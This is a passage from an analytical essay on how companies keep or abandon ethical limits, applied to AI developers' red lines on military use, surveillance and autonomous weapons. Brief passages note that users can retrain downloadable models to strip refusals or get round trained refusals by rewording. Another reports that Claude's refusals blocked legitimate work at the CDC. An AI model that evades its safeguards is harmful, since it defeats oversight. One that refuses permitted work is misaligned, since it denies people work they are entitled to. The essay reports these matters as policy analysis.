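*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a related problem, in which competitors weaken their own safety precautions to win a race. In the model, several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between zero and a maximum, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works without a disaster.

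A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 minus its "enmity", which runs from 0 (it doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster). When the maximum capability is high, differences in skill mostly decide the race, so a team gains little by cutting safety.

The table gives the probability of disaster when every team makes its best choice given the others' choices. The probabilities come from applying the paper's formulas to teams with full enmity whose capability can range from 0 to 2.

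| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding competitors makes disaster much more likely here. With more teams, each has a smaller chance of winning, so it gives up less by lowering its safety. But if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, adding teams can reduce the danger. Only weak teams then risk lowering their safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

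Information about teams' capabilities raises the danger because a leader who can see a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead. Teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. But when enmity and the importance of skill are both low, teams can be safer knowing everyone's capability than knowing only their own.

Knowing how capable a rival is can start a race, but knowing that it will keep its limit can prevent one. The race model is therefore consistent with the model with two suppliers, where a firm that learns of its competitor's refusal can safely refuse too. Firms that want to support each other's limits have more reason to disclose what they will refuse than how close they are to the next breakthrough.

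The model's assumptions fit safety promises better than limits on military work. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model makes a disaster equally bad for every firm. Surveillance and weapons mostly harm other people, so a supplier has less selfish reason to hold back. The firms in the model also choose only once, cannot make binding agreements and have no government as a customer.

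In a newer model, too, the risk rises with the number of competitors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models AI companies that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe. When two companies compete, they put 11 per cent of their computing power into making models more capable. With three companies the share is 50 per cent, and with four it is 95 per cent, the most the model allows. The probability of catastrophe rises from 53 to 75 to 81 per cent. Gan fitted the model to figures for three companies taken from a scenario, so the direction of the change means more than the percentages. When one company slows down, its rivals slow down by less, and the benefit is much smaller than that of a rule binding everyone.

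*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result, in which players race however large the shared catastrophe would be. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), which tested human participants, found that being behind drove unsafe choices. That fits Anthropic's fear of losing ground to less careful developers, though an idealised game is very different from how a company makes decisions.

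### Voluntary codes and abandoned technologies

Research on voluntary industry codes draws on far more data than the history of corporate red lines does. The American chemical industry launched one such code, Responsible Care, in October 1989, a month after the Canberra conference on chemical weapons. The Chemical Manufacturers Association required its members, about 180 firms, to adopt it. The code contained more than 100 management practices, but firms set their own targets and assessed their own progress. The association, whose approach a board member described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", had never expelled a firm for falling short.

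In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested whether the code worked, using emissions records from about 3,600 facilities. Members did not reduce their pollution faster than non-members between 1990 and 1996, and in some of the tests they improved more slowly. The whole industry cut its emissions, weighted by toxicity, by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise progress that the code had not caused. The association had also attracted a disproportionate number of heavy polluters, which could use membership to look respectable.

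The statistics explain only a small part of the differences between facilities, and members may have reported their emissions more honestly. Still, the result matches what happened to limits that only the firm's own managers could enforce. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry's code, which another researcher judged highly successful. The nuclear industry had fewer firms, less competition, and a federal regulator that could punish a plant the industry's own inspectors had criticised. In a later Tuck School of Business article, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King lists outside pressure and impartial checks among the features of codes that work.

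The AI companies Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to a code of their own, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. It provides for safety controls and audits, which Responsible Care lacked in its early years, but Gan notes that it has no penalties and does not limit the speed of development.

Studies of technological restraint are more encouraging. An essay on Verfassungsblog, a site for legal debate, argues that AI developers may be able to hold back, because history offers many possible examples of restraint, including delays of decades or even centuries. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* collects technologies that people left alone despite large incentives. One is geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, which the collection values at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century.

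These examples show that restraint can hold despite a large reward, but they are weaker evidence about companies under pressure from a buyer. The main actors in the geoengineering case are large countries and global organisations, which no customer can replace with a more willing supplier. Such lists can also include technologies that nobody built because they worked badly or cost too much, rather than out of restraint.

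### What thirteen cases cannot show

These cases do not show how likely a limit is to survive, because they are only the ones that left public records. Three firms or pairs of firms in the table kept their limits throughout, but that does not mean a new limit has about a one-in-four chance of surviving.

The cases also don't show which condition mattered when several arrived together. Between 1946 and 1950, DuPont got a new president and no longer had an obvious substitute, a war began, and Truman sent the company a letter. Any of these could have changed its answer. Legal cover mattered most in the communications cases, but those were all secret, so secrecy may explain part of its apparent effect. The nine ranked conditions, treated as yes-or-no questions, can combine in 512 ways, and thirteen cases cover very few of them.

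The companies also influenced one another. ITT acted on what it heard about its competitors, and the AI companies negotiated with the same Pentagon officials and watched each other's results. The evidence on motives comes largely from executives with reputations to protect or officials defending a programme. Most of the firms are American, and the only one that a dictatorship confronted lost its owner.

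If Anthropic gave up its red lines at the next contract negotiation, that alone would move isolation up the ranking, perhaps above war.

The cases are more reliable for ruling out explanations, because one clear counterexample is enough. Google's reversal shows that a limit can disappear without a war, a secret request or a known government threat, and ITT's shows that one can disappear in three days.

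## What the cases imply for AI developers' red lines

### Should a firm hold at all?

A company can keep to an ethical limit that is wrong. Henry Ford refused to build engines for Britain while France was collapsing, and few people would now consider his refusal a good example to follow. AI developers therefore need to know when their red lines are worth keeping, as well as how to keep them.

Dow's president and the Pentagon both argued that elected governments, not suppliers, should make military decisions. A practical reason for this is that an army buys from thousands of firms, and if each attached its own conditions, a commander would have to work out whose rules applied to each operation. Hegseth said in January 2026 that the Pentagon wanted AI models "without ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications", according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around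 the Pentagon’s Use of AI*.

This argument is strongest when elected representatives have openly made a decision. In 1950 Truman asked DuPont in writing for the new reactors and sought the money from Congress. The officials who ran SHAMROCK asked companies to break a law Congress had passed, and avoided a public debate about changing it. Congress has mostly left the rules for military AI undecided. Newswav reports that Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan, told Pentagon officials at a hearing, "We have really no guidelines for you all, really no law," and blamed Congress. Where the law sets no limit, an "all lawful uses" clause leaves the choice to the defense secretary. He answers to an elected president, but a firm has less reason to treat his demand as the considered will of the voters.

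A supplier can also argue that refusing is different from vetoing, because it gives up the business and leaves the government free to buy elsewhere, as Britain did from Packard. Amodei's offer to help the Pentagon change suppliers fits this view. The argument weakens when nobody else can supply the product or the customer already depends on it. Musk's refusal to extend Starlink's coverage off Crimea came close to deciding whether the Ukrainian attack could succeed. A supplier that wants to be free to refuse should therefore announce its limits before the customer relies on it, and help the customer move to a replacement.

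Developers are sometimes right to drop a limit when circumstances change. OpenAI's old ban on "military and warfare" would have barred an army hospital from using ChatGPT. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons mainly because Claude was too unreliable to run them. If a later model made fewer fatal mistakes than soldiers do, that reason would no longer apply, and keeping the limit might lead to more deaths. His objection to mass surveillance, by contrast, doesn't depend on how well Claude works.

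A developer can prepare for such changes by publishing, with each limit, the conditions that would lead it to change that limit. Ford never did this, so his exceptions looked like excuses. The risk is that managers will decide the conditions have been met just as a large contract comes up.

### Wording that outsiders can check

Google's 2018 ban on AI for weapons was so vague that nobody could say whether it covered Project Maven, the contract that had prompted it. Much of the current wording is just as vague. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

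Legislators have drafted wording that developers could borrow. A Senate committee's version of the annual defence bill would require autonomous weapons to let human operators supervise and stop them, switch safely to manual control, and keep records of how they selected targets. An inspector can check whether a record exists much more easily than whether someone's judgement was "appropriate".

Slotkin's bill, the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would bar the Pentagon from using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States without "an individualized, articulable legal basis", wherever the data came from, including location records bought from a broker. Using AI to watch even one person without such a basis would break the rule, so the bill does not need to define how many people make surveillance "mass".

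But when a limit is worded precisely, a customer can also see how to get around it. If a contract requires a human to approve every target, an officer who approves one every two seconds complies with it. Mobay's refusal to have a part in "things that could end up in chemical weapons" left less room for such evasion. A developer can state a limit's purpose beside the precise rule, but then someone has to interpret that purpose, and the Pentagon objects to letting the supplier do it.

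### Limits shared with competitors

ITT gave in when it heard that it might be the only company refusing. If developers agreed on shared limits, officials could not isolate one of them in this way. However, US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, including some that aim to protect the public.

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* explains that a joint decision to restrict access to new models could resemble an agreement to limit output. Courts might treat that as illegal without considering its benefits. Even when courts weigh benefits, public safety arguments tend to fare badly. Companies' lawyers are therefore cautious. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, testified that its members had not even discussed how to counter distillation, in which a rival trains its model on the outputs of theirs. A joint refusal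 to sell to the Pentagon would look like a boycott, so it would probably worry the lawyers more.

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July 2026, would let companies jointly delay or limit the development, release or use of AI if their exclusive purpose was to reduce one of the security risks in the bill. They would first have to describe the risk and the restriction to the Justice Department in writing. If sued, they would have to prove their good faith. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop an agreement likely to increase the risks overall.

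The risks listed in the bill include theft by hostile states, help with biological or offensive cyber weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, and loss of human control over AI. They do not include domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons in general. Developers could therefore agree on something like the pause that Anthropic promised on its own in 2023, but the bill would not protect an agreement to adopt Anthropic's two military red lines.

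Google supports the bill, according to Senator Banks's office (2026). The Just Security article also favours it, though its authors' institute advised the sponsors. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had also tried to get a narrow exemption through the annual defence bill. One drawback is that the Justice Department would have to keep companies' notices secret, so the public might not learn of a joint delay unless the companies announced it.

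Without an exemption, each developer can set its limits independently and publish them. Its competitors then know what it will refuse, which gives them some of the reassurance of an agreement with less legal risk.

Shared limits could let a handful of executives make policy for an elected government, which is a larger problem than antitrust law. A lone supplier can defend its refusal by saying that the government may buy elsewhere, but that defence fails if the few companies with the best models all refuse together. This is a good reason to confine shared limits to extreme uses, or to ask Congress to approve them.

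### A procedure for changing limits

Google's post announcing its 2025 principles did not mention dropping the ban on weapons. A company could instead commit to publishing the old and new wording side by side, giving its reasons, and waiting 90 days before a change takes effect. Turner's plan for a review body at Google DeepMind had some of these features.

A 90-day notice period would have let employees and customers object while Google's ban was still in force, and Google would have had to explain why it was also removing the clause on surveillance. But notice would not have saved the ban. If Google had announced the change on 4 February 2025, the ban would have ended on 5 May, still two months before the Pentagon contract.

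A fixed procedure for changing limits could also help a company facing an ultimatum, such as the three days Hegseth gave Anthropic. Executives who cannot change a limit by the deadline can say so without appearing to defy the official, though he may still punish the delay.

A board can still repeal a procedure that it adopted itself. Doing so in public would be embarrassing, but Google and Anthropic both accepted some embarrassment when they weakened their limits. A procedure would be more binding if an outside body had to consent to changes. None of the thirteen cases tested such an arrangement, so the argument for it rests more on reasoning than on history.

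### Contract terms and technical restrictions

A contract term is easy to write, and either side can show it to a judge. But the developer may never learn of a breach. Anthropic, for example, cannot see what the military asks Claude to do. Training a model to refuse certain requests, or running a filter on the developer's own servers, can restrict uses that the developer never sees or has no time to review.

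Technical restrictions are less useful to companies that let anyone download their models. Just Security points out that users can cheaply retrain such a model to remove its refusals. They can also run it without the developer's filters.

In September 2026, the D.C. Circuit gave suppliers a different reason to hesitate. Its majority counted the restrictions trained into Claude as grounds for upholding Anthropic's supply-chain-risk designation. If that reading stands, a limit that works creates more legal risk for the supplier than one the customer can ignore. Refusals can also block legitimate work, as Claude's did at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

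A developer could reduce both problems by disclosing every restriction it has trained into a model, letting the military test the model before relying on it, and warning of changes in later versions. The military could then plan around the refusals. This would address the concern about hidden or sudden failures, but not the objection to a supplier setting any restriction.

### Review dates for secret arrangements

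SHAMROCK lasted 30 years partly because nobody at RCA or ITT had to decide whether to continue it. A developer with classified contracts could require each one to lapse after a year unless someone approves it again. New managers would then learn what their company was doing, as Greenish did when he found the copying machine at Western Union International. They could also ask whether the technology had changed since the last approval, which might have revealed what the NSA was doing with the magnetic tapes.

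Each new NSA letter after 2001 gave the phone companies a natural point to review their cooperation, but they made little use of it. The inspector general recorded no objection from them even in March 2004, when the letters no longer had the attorney general's approval. Frequent renewal can become a formality when the same few people handle it every time.

A better review would therefore need a reviewer who had no part in the original agreement and has a security clearance. The government grants clearances, so it could obstruct the review, much as the White House controlled which outside lawyers the phone companies could consult. A developer would do best to get the reviewer's clearance written into the contract before work begins.

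### Enough money to lose the contract

An AI developer can more easily refuse a government's demands if it has many commercial customers, cash in reserve and little defence revenue. The debts of Hugo Junkers's aircraft company gave the German government leverage over it even before the Nazis came to power. Occidental and Mobay had a large civilian market for the chemical they withheld from the Army.

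The value of a disputed contract is a poor guide to how much money a developer needs to be able to refuse it. Anthropic forecast losses of at least ten times the value of its Pentagon agreement. Even if that forecast was too high, a developer should plan for punishment as well as the lost sale. Having enough money to refuse also doesn't ensure that a company will do so. Google was among the richest companies in the world when it deleted its ban.

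Pursuing money can also weaken other limits. Frontier developers need huge sums for computing power, and investors may be less willing to provide the money if a company falls behind. A company racing to build up its reserves may be more tempted to loosen its safety promises when competitors don't match them.

### State laws on safety frameworks

If a limit became law, it would bind every developer, so none would have to refuse alone. California, New York and Illinois have taken a step in this direction by regulating the safety frameworks that developers first wrote voluntarily.

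California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on companies that develop the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Companies may not make materially false statements about whether they are following their frameworks, and they must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

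New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will also require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish frameworks, but gives them only 72 hours to report critical incidents. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028.

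These laws make it riskier for a developer to publish one policy and secretly follow another. Audits should help, because outsiders otherwise depend mostly on the company's own account and on whistleblowers.

The laws largely let developers decide what to promise, so they can choose their own thresholds and later loosen them. California's SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic narrowed its promise to pause. It requires developers to publish such changes and give reasons, but they do not need permission. Fines are also small. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue at which its law begins to apply.

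Military red lines fall almost entirely outside this approach. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of mass casualties or at least a billion dollars in damage, and it excludes lawful activity by the federal government. A developer could drop its ban on domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons without changing its safety framework.

### Federal bills on weapons and surveillance

Congress could set those limits for the Pentagon, and several members tried to after the dispute with Anthropic. Senator Adam Schiff of California was drafting a bill in March 2026, according to Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026). Slotkin introduced her AI Guardrails Act the same month. Besides its surveillance rule, it would bar the Pentagon from using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, or from using autonomous weapons to kill "without appropriate levels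 of human judgment and supervision".

Slotkin's bill would let the defense secretary waive the rule on autonomous weapons for up to a year at a time. He would have to certify that extraordinary circumstances required it and that the weapon was no more likely than trained human operators to do something its commander did not intend. He would also have to notify Congress within five days. The comparison with human operators resembles Amodei's view that the limit should depend on reliability, but the secretary would be judging his own department's weapons. The surveillance rule has no waiver, but it covers only the Pentagon, so the FBI and immigration authorities could still use AI in ways the bill forbids the military to.

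Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York proposed a broader bill in June. It would require senior officials to approve the riskiest military uses of AI and notify Congress, and would generally bar fully autonomous weapons. The bill had no cosponsors when she announced it, according to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026), and she planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the defence bill. It would still let the military use AI in many ways, including in semiautonomous systems for missile defence and for identifying targets. González, a defender of the legislation quoted in Responsible Statecraft, called it misleading to suggest that the bill would "prohibit" the military's use of AI.

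The Senate Armed Services Committee included milder rules in the defence bill it finished drafting on 10 June. The bill would ban AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon and would write the Pentagon's existing review of autonomous weapons into law. It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI. Its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in other Democratic senators' proposals, according to the Arms Control Association. Anthropic most needed Congress to act on surveillance, because Amodei had complained that the law had not caught up with AI.

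Senate Democrats then blocked the defence bill over objections to the war with Iran. On 14 July the Senate voted 50 to 46 to take it up, short of the 60 votes needed (Zengerle, 2026, *US Senate Democrats block $1.15 trillion defense bill over Iran war objections*). The House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 to 212. Republicans planned to attach a disputed voting law to it (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House bill with the Senate committee's draft. There is no public sign that Congress had enacted the AI limits by early December.

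If Congress did pass them, "all lawful uses" clauses would start to support restraint. Google, OpenAI and xAI agreed to allow whatever the law permits, so a statutory ban would apply to the Pentagon's use of all their models without new contract negotiations.

A law can also make a stricter company's position harder to defend. Once Congress has allowed autonomous weapons under certain conditions, a developer that refuses to support them is opposing a decision by Congress, no longer just setting a limit where the law has none. A law also doesn't guarantee that companies will comply in secret. Section 605 gave the telegraph companies legal grounds to withhold their customers' messages, but they handed them over anyway.

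### Where the analogy with older industries fails

DuPont's responsibility for plutonium ended when it delivered the material. An AI developer that runs a model on its own servers can update or withdraw it at any time, so it can still act if it learns of a misuse. That control makes it harder for the developer to claim that the customer alone is responsible. It also gives governments more to fear, because the developer can cut off a product they already rely on. In 1967, Dow could not disable napalm it had already delivered. SpaceX is the closest precedent, because it could change Starlink's coverage during a war. A developer has less control when the military installs a model on its own isolated computers, though the military will still want the developer's newer versions.

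A developer can also train its model to refuse certain tasks. The nearest equivalent in the older cases is Western Union's insistence that its own staff handle the telegrams. A trained refusal can apply the company's limit to millions of requests without a manager seeing any of them, but a user may get around it by rewording the request.

A model's uses are also much harder to list than a chemical's. Occidental and Mobay could tell why the Army wanted thionyl chloride, because the Army was buying 80 tons for a known weapons programme. A lawyer preparing a lawsuit and an agency watching protesters may both ask a model to summarise a hundred people's messages, and their requests may look the same. A developer can refuse all military customers, which is easy to check but excludes military hospitals and payroll offices. If it bars particular uses instead, it must find out what its customers are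 doing, and it usually cannot do that on a classified network.

Models also change faster than most products in the older cases. Magnetic tape alone made SHAMROCK far more intrusive, although nobody renegotiated the arrangement. A frontier developer may release several models in a year, each able to do things that the parties to its existing contracts did not foresee. A limit written for a model that could summarise documents may not usefully constrain one that can run an investigation by itself.
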